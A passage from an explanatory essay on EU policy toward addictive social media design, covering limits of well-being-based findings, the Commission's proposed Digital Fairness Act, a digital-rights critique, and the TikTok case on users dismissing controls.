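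A platform can measure that without settling what its users would naturally have wanted or what its algorithm was trained to seek. But the case is limited to damage to well-being. If a feed narrowed someone's interests from ten subjects to chess and cookery, and they felt fine, this finding would give a regulator no obvious reason to object.

All of these findings are preliminary. A further law may follow, as the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Among many other things, it would let people turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal in *The EU Promises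 Digital Fairness* (2026) but objects that it still leaves too much to users. The Commission's case against TikTok supports this objection, because the Commission found that people easily dismissed the controls they already had. Turning the features off by default would deal with this better, since viewers would then get autoplay only if they chose it.
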